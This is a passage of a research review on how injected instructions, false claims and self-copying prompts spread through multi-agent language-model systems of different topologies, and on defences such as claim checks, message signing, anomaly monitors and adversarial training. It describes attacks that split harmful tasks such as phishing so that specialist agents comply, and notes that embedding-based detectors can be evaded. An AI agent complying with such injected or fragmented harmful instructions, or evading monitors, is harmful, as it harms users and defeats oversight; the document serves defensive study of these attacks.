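| Niu and colleagues | one agent with a false answer | neighbours converted | ring | full mesh |
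| Jamshidi | planted claims or biased verifier | hallucinated claims | ring | scale-free |
| Liu and colleagues | agent seeking private data | details leaked | chain | complete graph |
| NetSafe | several attacks | performance after attack | long distances | dense networks |
| Zhou and colleagues (CORBA) | self-copying blocking instruction | agents blocked | random graph | star |
| Arif and colleagues | attack in two halves | marker in output | star | directed acyclic graph |
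| Huang, Zhou and colleagues | one faulty agent | drop in performance | hierarchy | linear |

Densely connected networks are the safest in four rows and the riskiest in three. Some of this disagreement is only apparent, because the studies did not all test the same topologies. Some rankings are also fragile. In the two-part attack, the safest and riskiest graphs differed by only 7 percentage points. These two factors do not explain all of the disagreement.

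### What counts as a failure

Changing the measure can change the ranking even within one set of runs. With Llama 70B in the browser, the star and the mesh are about equally risky when only completed harmful tasks count (35 and 36 percent), but the star is riskier when any harmful action counts (61 percent versus 43 percent). The injection tests by Liang and colleagues show a larger reversal when topologies are ranked by how often the target obeyed the planted text instead of how well the text survived.

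A summary score can also hide the damage. In *Corrupting Ties*, replacing the fourth agent's answer in a chain of Gemma-4-12B agents changed up to 20 percent of the final decisions. The fairness score hardly changed, because the altered decisions affected men and women similarly or cancelled each other out. The chain therefore looks robust when judged by that score alone.

### Where the corruption enters

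Of the reasons the rankings differ, the attacker's entry position has the clearest evidence. In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, with everything else unchanged, the star was riskier than a fully connected group when the attacker was at the hub and safer when it was at a leaf. A study that reports one number for the star has either picked one attacker position or averaged over several, and the star's ranking depends on that choice.

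The ranking also depends on whether the attack corrupts an agent or a channel. A corrupted agent can send a false claim to every agent that reads its messages. If only one channel is corrupted, the sender still has the right answer and can pass it on by other routes, which a mesh has and a one-way chain does not. *MESA* tested a corrupted channel, so its threat favors dense networks more than the one tested by Niu and colleagues, who gave an agent a false answer.

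Averaging over channels also makes dense networks look safer. The seven-agent chain has 6 two-way channels and the full mesh has 21. At the customer-service success rates, the sum over all channels is 6 × 0.35 = 2.1 for the chain and 21 × 0.10 = 2.1 for the mesh. If every channel had the same small chance of being corrupted, the two systems would be equally risky, even though the chain's success rate per channel is 3.5 times the mesh's.

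### Rounds, messages and the last word

Niu and colleagues point out that changing the topology also changes the volume of communication unless the experimenter fixes a budget. In *Corrupting Ties*, five agents gave 15 responses in the fully connected network and the mesh (three rounds each), 6 in the star and the cycle, and 5 in the chain. Agents in the dense networks therefore had more chances to reconsider as well as more neighbours.

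One comparison suggests that an extra turn helps. The cycle is the chain plus a final step where the first agent decides again. No matter which answer the researchers replaced, this final decision changed less often than the last decision in the chain. But the first agent could also see its own earlier answer, and this, rather than the extra turn, might have made the difference.

The effect of group size depends on the number of rounds. Liu and colleagues found that private data leaked faster at first in larger groups, but the final level of leakage was slightly lower. A test that stopped after one round could therefore rank group sizes differently from a test that ran for ten. None of the comparisons in the table separates the effect of rounds or messages from the effect of topology.

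The way agents reach a final decision can also affect the rankings. In *Corrupting Ties*, majority voting explains part of the dense networks' advantage, but not the stability of their individual agents. No study in the table ran a star or a cycle with a vote at the end, which would separate the effect of voting from that of topology.

### How much of the goal each agent sees

Hagag and colleagues favour an explanation based on what each agent knows about the task. In their star, an orchestrator gave each specialist one small instruction at a time. Each specialist started with a fresh context and never saw the user's request. In a phishing task, one specialist filled in the email's recipient, subject and body, another clicked "send", and neither refused. Agents in the mesh could see the whole goal, so any of them could recognise it as harmful. In the coding chain, later agents received a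 design that looked like an ordinary specification.

Two of the paper's results fit this explanation poorly. The star's orchestrator received the complete request, but in the browser it refused only 45 percent of harmful tasks at the planning stage, compared with 75 percent for the single agent. Orchestrators that handed the work to one executor instead of several specialists refused 82 to 94 percent. Dividing a task into small actions seems to make the orchestrator itself less likely to refuse.

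The memory test is the other problem. If specialists comply because they can't see the goal, then showing every agent the full history of actions and reasoning should help. In the browser star, GPT-4o's specialists still refused only 2 percent of the time, and harmful completion went from 31 to 33 percent. Across both topologies and all three tests, shared memory raised GPT-4o's harmful completion in four cases, lowered it in one and left it unchanged in one:

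| Test | Star, private memory | Star, shared | Mesh, private memory | Mesh, shared |
| - | - | - | - | - |
| Browser | 31.0% | 33.0% | 7.0% | 8.0% |
| Coding | 17.5% | 23.8% | 20.6% | 15.0% |
| Desktop | 9.1% | 9.1% | 13.6% | 18.2% |

The paper classifies these six cases as one consistent improvement, two deteriorations and three with no clear effect, because it also includes an intermediate condition in which agents see only their own past reasoning. The changes are small. The two largest, both in coding, were ten more harmful tasks in the star and nine fewer in the mesh, out of 160, and chance could plausibly explain both. Llama 70B's rate rose from 35 to 45 percent in the browser star but fell from 36 to 34 percent in the mesh.

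When the threat is a false message, agents' access to evidence may matter more than their knowledge of the goal. In *MESA*, attack success reached about 35 percent in customer service but only 7 percent in a debate task. The customer-service agents each held different facts, so a supervisor had little to check a corrupted message against, while the debating agents could all see the question. These results support the idea, but the two tasks differ in many other ways that could also explain the gap.

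### The model, the task and the label

The choice of model is the easiest explanation to test, since a researcher can change the model and keep everything else the same. The model clearly affects the size of the differences between topologies. In *Corrupting Ties*, switching on Qwen3-8B's thinking mode reduced the injection's effect on fairness most in the chain and the cycle, where it had been largest, so the topologies became more alike. The evidence that the model can reverse a ranking is weaker. In the browser test, the order of the three topologies with Claude Sonnet 4 was the reverse of the order with GPT-4o, but Claude Sonnet 4's rates were only 1, 3 and 5 tasks out of 100.

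The kind of task seems to have affected the ranking more. In Hagag and colleagues' results, the chain was the riskiest of the three topologies for every model tested on coding or desktop tasks, but not for any model on browser tasks. The division of tools also differed by task. Each browser specialist could perform one kind of action, but three of the four coding specialists could run Python. The coding chain's sequence (design, code, review, test) also resembles normal engineering work, which the researchers think made harmful requests look legitimate.

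Systems with the same topology can also differ in design. The six star systems that used GPT-4o for browser tasks completed between 3 and 38 percent of the harmful tasks, depending on how they divided the work. That range is wider than the one between the star, chain and mesh in the first table. The chain and mesh also lacked the star's orchestrator, so they had four agents instead of five. The comparison between topologies therefore combines the effect of how the agents were connected with the effect of having an orchestrator.

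### What the cascade models predicted

Ranked by epidemic threshold, the mesh is at the greatest risk and the chain at the least, which broadly matches the results of Niu and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and NetSafe. An adoption threshold of 30 percent largely reverses that ranking, and the reversed order broadly matches the results of *Corrupting Ties* and *MESA*.

This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because one model or the other can explain a dense network doing well or badly. It is little evidence unless someone chooses the model before seeing the result. Neither model obviously explains the ranking of Liang and colleagues, which has the star at the top and both the chain and the mesh at the bottom. Neither applies to a malicious user's direct request, since nothing has to pass from a corrupted agent to a clean one.

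Xie and colleagues searched a grid for the values of β and δ that best reproduced each topology's infection curve, then judged the model against that same curve. This tests how well the model fits a known curve, but not whether values from one topology can predict the curve of another. They report no test of prediction, but a rough one is possible with their numbers.

In their one-way chain of five agents, the codeword starts at the first agent and has four more rounds in which to move. Ignoring recovery, it advances by one agent per round with probability β, so the expected coverage is

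$$\frac{1+4\beta}{5}.$$

When calibrated on the chain (β = 0.92), the model predicts that 94 percent of the chain's agents will be infected, close to the measured 92 percent. The prediction for the chain falls to 50 percent if the model uses the mesh's β of 0.37 instead.

β isn't a fixed property of the agent, and the fitted values can change even when the wiring doesn't. Xie and colleagues fitted these values to two sets of runs of AutoGen's group chat, both without any defence. The growth ratio βρ/δ was about 540 in the first fit and 8 in the second, mostly because δ rose from 0.002 to 0.10. Final coverage was 99 percent in the first set and 76 percent in the second, so the runs evidently differed by more than chance, but a designer would not know which ratio to use for the next system.

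### One number for three arrangements

A model might transfer better if it describes how an agent balances its sources instead of giving each message a fixed chance. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* sets out one of this kind. Agent $i$'s next belief mixes its original opinion $s_i$, its current belief $b_i$ and a weighted sum of its neighbours' beliefs:

$$b_i(t+1)=\gamma s_i+(1-\gamma)\Bigl[\alpha b_i(t)+(1-\alpha)\sum_j w_jb_j(t)\Bigr].$$

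Here γ is the agent's stubbornness and α is the weight it gives its current belief. Let the attacker's belief stay at 1, let every other agent start from an original opinion of 0, and let agents weigh their neighbours equally. Once beliefs settle, each clean agent's belief is a fixed fraction $r$ of its neighbours' average, where

$$r=\frac{(1-\gamma)(1-\alpha)}{1-(1-\gamma)\alpha}.$$

With the attacker at the hub, the hub is each leaf's only neighbour, so every leaf settles at $r$. Reading the measured success rate of 65 percent as a belief level gives $r=0.65$. The same value then predicts the other two arrangements of six agents:

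| Arrangement | Forecast | Measured |
| - | - | - |
| Star, attacker at the hub | used to set $r$ | 65% |
| Fully connected | 27% | 33% |
| Star, attacker at a leaf | 14% | 24% |

The model gives this order for any $r$ between 0 and 1, so only the sizes of the forecast rates test it. Both forecasts are too low, the leaf's by a wide margin. One possible reason is that the measured rates average over several models and kinds of defender, which a single $r$ can't represent. Treating a success rate as a belief is also crude. Still, the forecast for the fully connected group is off by 6 points, a much smaller error than for the chain when using the β taken from the mesh.

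Liang and colleagues came closest to publishing a forecast. They used the same range of exponents for all five topologies instead of fitting each one, and compared each agent's predicted contamination with how much of the planted text remained in its output. The model slightly overestimated contamination but mostly ranked the agents correctly. It did not predict whether an agent would obey the text it received.

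## Containing the spread by wiring and by checks

A small infection grows when βρ exceeds δ. A defence can therefore lower ρ by removing edges, lower β by making each message less likely to corrupt its reader, or raise δ by making corrupted agents drop the content sooner. In the seven-agent mesh with β at 0.05 and δ at 0.2, the infection would stop growing if ρ fell from 6 to below 4, if β fell below 0.033, or if δ rose above 0.3. A defender who can't apply these measures to every agent has to choose which agents to protect.

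### Fewer edges

Rewiring the mesh as a star lowers ρ to 2.45, which is enough to contain the spread in this example. But edges also carry useful information, and changing the topology can affect how well the system does its ordinary work. In the desktop test by Hagag and colleagues, the star completed only about half as many ordinary tasks as the chain.

Removing edges can even help the attacker if agents weigh their sources. With an adoption threshold of 0.3, a single corrupted agent in the mesh persuades no one. But if a defence wrongly silences three clean agents, the corrupted agent supplies a third of what the other three read. Those three adopt the content, and the silenced agents then adopt it from them.

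### Which agents to protect

Epidemiologists face the same choice with a limited supply of vaccine. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani (2002), in *Immunization of complex networks*, compared two strategies on simulated networks with six links per node on average. An immune node can neither catch the infection nor pass it on. If a random share $g$ of nodes is immune, the ratio of infection to recovery, λ, falls in effect to $\lambda(1-g)$. The infection dies out once this drops below the epidemic threshold $\lambda_c$, so the share that needs protection is

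$$g_c=1-\frac{\lambda_c}{\lambda}.$$

At an infection rate λ of 0.25, immunising about 39 percent of nodes at random stopped the infection in a network where nodes had similar numbers of links. In a network with a few very large hubs, the epidemic threshold $\lambda_c$ shrinks as the network grows, so $g_c$, the share of nodes that must be immunised at random, approaches 1. The formulas give a $g_c$ of 71 percent for 10,000 nodes and 81 percent for a million. Immunising only about 16 percent was enough when the best-connected nodes were chosen first. According to *Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks*, the share needed for this targeted strategy stays exponentially small over a wide range of infection rates.

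Targeting requires a map of the network. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) notes that such maps are usually incomplete and describes strategies that need only local information. One is to pick a node at random and immunise one of its neighbours, which tends to be better connected. In the seven-agent star, this protects the hub six times out of seven, compared with one time in seven if the immunised node is chosen at random. This strategy could be useful when agents share files that are missing from the network diagram, as long as logs show who reads whose output.

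If the star's hub is made immune, the infection can't spread between the leaves, so ρ falls to 0. Making one agent in the mesh immune lowers ρ only to 5, because the other six still form a mesh.

### A check that stops half the messages

Real checks are less reliable than immunity. Suppose a check stops half of the corrupted messages that one agent sends, which halves that agent's column in the adjacency matrix. If the check is at the star's hub, the number of routes from leaf to leaf grows by a factor of 3 instead of 6 every two rounds, so ρ falls from √6 (about 2.45) to √3 (about 1.73).

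In the mesh, let $x$ be the checked agent's weight in the principal eigenvector and $y$ the weight of each other agent. Then

$$\rho x=6y,\qquad \rho y=5y+\tfrac12x,$$

which gives $\rho^2-5\rho-3=0$ and a ρ of 5.54. The same method gives the other values for the mesh:

| Agents with a check | ρ without checks | ρ with checks |
| - | - | - |
| Star, the hub | 2.45 | 1.73 |
| Star, one leaf | 2.45 | 2.35 |
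| Mesh, one agent | 6.00 | 5.54 |
| Mesh, four agents | 6.00 | 4.21 |
| Mesh, five agents | 6.00 | 3.79 |
| Mesh, all seven agents | 6.00 | 3.00 |

The hub sends half of all messages in the star, while each agent in the mesh sends a seventh. The mesh therefore needs four checks to match the proportional reduction that one check achieves at the hub. At the rates used above, it needs five to stop the infection from growing.

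The star's disadvantage is that containment depends on one check. If that check fails, ρ rises 41 percent, back to 2.45. If one of the seven checks in the mesh fails, ρ rises 13 percent, from 3.00 to 3.39.

If the hub does its own checking, the check is also most likely to fail when the hub is already corrupted. An injection that gets the hub to adopt some content may also get it to approve that content. A check in separate software that the hub's input can't alter avoids this problem.

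### Checking each claim

Xie and colleagues built such a check as a layer of software that sits between the agents and leaves the communication graph unchanged. It splits each message into claims, compares them with a record of claims it has already confirmed, and forwards those that follow from the record. If a claim contradicts the record, the layer returns the message to the sender with the evidence and asks for a rewrite. Blocking a false claim lowers β, and correcting the sender should raise δ.

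Each mode handles all other claims differently. Speed mode forwards them tagged as unverified. Strict mode checks them all against a knowledge base, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Balanced mode does this only for claims from hubs, which here means agents that combine results, summarise or make decisions.

The researchers tested the software on MetaGPT, AutoGen and LangGraph, using false claims presented plainly, as company policy or as a security matter. They compared it with three simpler defences. The table shows averages over all these tests, with tokens and time per usable, uninfected result:

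| Defence | Final product not infected | Usable and not infected | Tokens | Time |
| - | - | - | - | - |
| Agents review their own output | 32% | 32% | 12,700 | 92 s |
| Filter for whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,900 | 99 s |
| Rules on message routing | 76% | 16% | 13,300 | 65 s |
| Claim checks, Speed | 89% | 88% | 21,200 | 150 s |
| Claim checks, Balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,800 | 180 s |
| Claim checks, Strict | 94% | 93% | 57,600 | 218 s |

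The message filter and the routing rules prevented infection mostly by keeping the system from finishing its work. The claim checks did much better, probably because they remove single claims and let the rest of a message through.

Without any defence, a run used about 7,400 tokens and took 41 seconds. Speed therefore uses roughly three times as many tokens and Strict eight times as many, although the undefended figures come from a separate set of runs.

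The averages include plainly stated claims, which mostly failed even without a defence. For the claims presented as policy or security matters, the three modes prevented infection in 86, 90 and 93 percent of runs. The weakest result was 58 percent, for Speed on LangGraph with claims presented as policy. Results for that presentation also show what it is worth to check only the hubs:

| Framework | Speed | Balanced | Strict |
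| - | - | - | - |
| LangGraph (star) | 58%, 14,400 tokens | 86%, 38,300 tokens | 85%, 37,900 tokens |
| MetaGPT (chain) | 85%, 16,000 tokens | 88%, 23,200 tokens | 95%, 49,600 tokens |
| AutoGen (mesh) | 97%, 30,000 tokens | 95%, 30,100 tokens | 100%, 77,800 tokens |

In the star, checking only the hubs prevented as many infections as checking every agent, which fits the theory of targeted immunisation. It saved no tokens, perhaps because most of the uncertain claims came from the supervisor anyway. In the mesh, Balanced used as many tokens as Speed, so the software seems to have found hardly any hubs to check. Each topology was tested in only one framework, so the differences could also come from the frameworks.

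More checking didn't always help. When the claim was presented as a security matter, each of the three modes prevented infection in 77 percent of LangGraph runs.

Blocking was essential. When Xie and colleagues kept the screening but removed the step that blocks and returns claims, the system avoided infection in only 3 percent of runs, compared with 2 percent without a defence. It still used almost five times as many tokens as the undefended system.

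The experiments did not include attackers who adapt to the defence. Such an attacker would presumably look for false claims that the record doesn't contradict and the knowledge base doesn't cover.

### Four defences in one system

Paul and Nandy added four defences to their six-agent financial system:

- Signing: every message carries a cryptographic signature and a record of where its content came from.
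- Sanitising: software checks the format and length of messages at each agent's boundary and looks for instructions.
- Scoped privileges: each agent can use only the tools its role requires, and the infrastructure enforces this.
- Anomaly detection: a separate monitor looks for unusual recipients, volumes or sequences of messages.

Together they reduced the success rate of injections from 31.2 to 4.2 percent. These are the rates by entry point:

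| Defence | User input | Tool results | Messages between agents | Orchestrator |
| - | - | - | - | - |
| System prompts only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signing | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Sanitising | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Scoped privileges | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Anomaly detection | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Some of these numbers are hard to make sense of. Weighting the last row by the number of attack types gives an overall rate of 3.2 percent, not 4.2 percent. Sanitising covers messages between agents, yet it had no effect on attacks sent through those messages.

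The result for signing is also surprising. Signing should stop outsiders from forging messages, because a signature proves which agent sent a message. It should do much less against an agent that has read a poisoned document and passes the instruction on, because a corrupted agent can sign a poisoned message as easily as a clean one. Signing should help more in that case if the record of origins shows the recipient that the text came from a document.

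Unlike the other three, scoped privileges limit what a corrupted agent can do. In the tests, they stopped every attempt to use a tool outside an agent's role, but they can't stop an agent from misusing a tool it legitimately has.

The delay was only 225 milliseconds for a job that normally took 4.8 seconds. False alarms may be the larger problem. The sanitiser's classifier wrongly flags 2.3 percent of harmless content. If that rate applies independently to each of the 15 messages in a typical job, 29 percent of clean jobs would have at least one false alarm.

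Paul and Nandy used the same 50 injections per attack type throughout, so nobody rewrote them to get past the new defences. They cite a review in which adaptive attackers succeeded more than 85 percent of the time against leading defences. The 4.2 percent is therefore best read as a result for attackers who don't know what defences they face.

### Finding the corrupted agent

Some defences try to identify corrupted agents from the way messages move through the graph. *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) converts each agent's messages into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their meaning. After each round, a graph neural network combines each agent's embedding with those of the agents it reads and estimates the probability that that agent is corrupted. G-Safeguard then cuts all outgoing edges of the agents it flags.

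In a chain of GPT-4o-mini agents answering common-sense questions, the attack success rate rose from 29 to 46 percent over three rounds without pruning. With pruning, it was 28 percent after three rounds, so pruning prevented the spread but hardly reduced the damage present at the start. The effect varied a lot. When agents running Llama 3.1 70B faced attacks through their tools, pruning lowered the final rate only from 70 to 61 percent.

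Cutting all of an agent's outgoing edges also discards its legitimate output, so false positives do significant harm. A later detector, *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), labels the three agents with the highest anomaly scores as attackers. If only one agent is corrupted, this rule cuts off at least two clean ones.

These detectors look for messages that stand out. *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail* (Zhang, Zheng and Chen, 2026) shows that attackers who know this can evade them, and that the warning signs fade faster in densely connected systems.

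*CASPIAN* (Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues, 2026) looks for cascades by measuring influence between agents instead of analyzing the meaning of single messages. The software estimates how well one agent's activity predicts what another does next, across messages, shared memory, tools and execution logs. It puts these estimates into a matrix and tracks the two largest singular values, which measure the strongest patterns of influence. It flags a possible cascade when these values grow and move closer together.

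For a symmetric matrix, the largest singular value equals the spectral radius. For a one-way chain, the spectral radius is 0 but the largest singular value is 1, so it can reflect influence in a pipeline that the epidemic threshold does not capture.

With the false-alarm rate set at 5 percent, CASPIAN detected 87 percent of attacks in AutoGen, compared with 62 percent for G-Safeguard and 28 to 36 percent for filters that read individual messages. It detected 79 percent within five turns of the injection and added less than 1 percent to the running time. (For a debate framework, the comparison with other methods gives 84 percent, but the more detailed results range from 72 to 76 percent.)

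Five turns can be too long, because the outdated notice in Xie and colleagues' study spread through whole group chats within three messages. CASPIAN also only raises an alarm and identifies the agents likely responsible, so other software or a person has to stop the spread. It correctly identified the agent where the attack began in 73 to 86 percent of successful cascades.

A false-alarm rate of 5 percent is high if attacks are rare. If one job in a thousand contains an attack, the monitor would raise about 58 false alarms for every correct one, so automatically stopping every job it flags would mostly stop harmless jobs. Venkatesh and colleagues do not study attackers who try to evade the monitor, which they leave to future work.

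Besides monitoring the system, Jamshidi's defence gives less weight to unreliable agents, checks their claims against external sources and isolates some of them. In a six-agent system, it lowered the share of hallucinated claims from 11.8 to 7.2 percent and raised factual accuracy from 81 to 87 percent. The estimated reproduction number fell from 1.08 to 0.81, but these estimates matched the measured growth poorly, so the drop in hallucinated claims is better evidence for the defence.

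### A paragraph of warning

The easiest defence on record to implement is a short paragraph in an agent's standing instructions. In their chain experiment, Papadopoulos and colleagues added one to the agents' system-prompt file, explaining that some agents carry self-spreading ideas and instructing the agents not to comply when asked to do something and pass it on.

Texts that told agents to carry out an action did not spread among the warned agents. Some warned agents also persuaded the infected agent to remove the text from its file. In the contagion model, the warning therefore lowered the infection rate β and raised the recovery rate δ of infected agents that met warned ones.

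The researchers then tried to defeat the warning. They ran their method for evolving texts for 15 generations against warned agents running Claude Haiku 4.5, and tested more than 150 texts. The language model that rewrote the texts had access to the full conversations, including the agents' reasons for refusing. No text spread beyond one hop. A similar attempt against unwarned agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 also failed.

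This is stronger evidence than a test with fixed attacks, but it covers only one kind of attacker. The method tends to produce texts containing an explicit request to be passed on, which is what the warning describes. Papadopoulos and colleagues say a text that first persuades the agent to ignore its instructions might still work.

The warning doesn't fully protect the agent that reads the text. In rare cases, a warned agent carried out the requested action and refused only to pass the instruction on. If the action is deleting files, the files are still deleted even though the instruction spreads no further.

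The warning could also disrupt ordinary teamwork. A supervisor may legitimately ask a manager to use a new file format and to tell the workers to do the same. An agent that took the warning literally would refuse such a request.

### Training the model to resist

Training can lower β in every agent that runs the model, without extra checks at each message. OpenAI did this for GPT‑5.6 using GPT‑Red, an automated attacker it had trained alongside a varied group of defending models. GPT‑Red earned a reward for making a defender fail, and the defenders earned one for resisting and finishing their original task. As the defenders improved, GPT‑Red had to find new attacks.

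In a set of scenarios it had not trained on, GPT‑Red found successful attacks against the older GPT‑5.1 in 84 percent of cases, compared with 13 percent for human testers. On OpenAI's hardest test of direct injections, GPT‑5.6 Sol failed a sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. OpenAI found no loss of general ability and no increase in wrongful refusals, so the improvement does not seem to come from the model simply doing less.

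GPT‑Red tries an attack, observes the response and adjusts, so this is a test against an adaptive attacker. But its training ended before it helped to train GPT‑5.6. An attacker trained against the finished model might do better, and OpenAI reports that further training of this kind keeps finding new attacks that break existing models.

The effect on spread could be very large. If β equalled GPT‑5.6 Sol's failure rate of 0.05 percent on GPT‑Red's direct injections, and δ were 0.2, an infection would grow only if ρ exceeded 400. A full mesh would need more than 401 agents to reach that level, so differences between small topologies would hardly matter. With the same δ and a β of 10 percent, the upper limit OpenAI gives for injections that imitate the model's own reasoning, an infection would grow if ρ exceeded 2, as it does in the seven-agent star.

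Neither figure measures copying, so neither is really a β. The average also hides how success varies between injections, which matters more for contagion. A failure rate of 0.05 percent could mean that every injection works once in 2,000 attempts, or that one injection in 2,000 works every time. In the second case, a successful injection that copies itself word for word reaches the next agent as the same text. If that agent runs the same model, β for that text could be close to 1.
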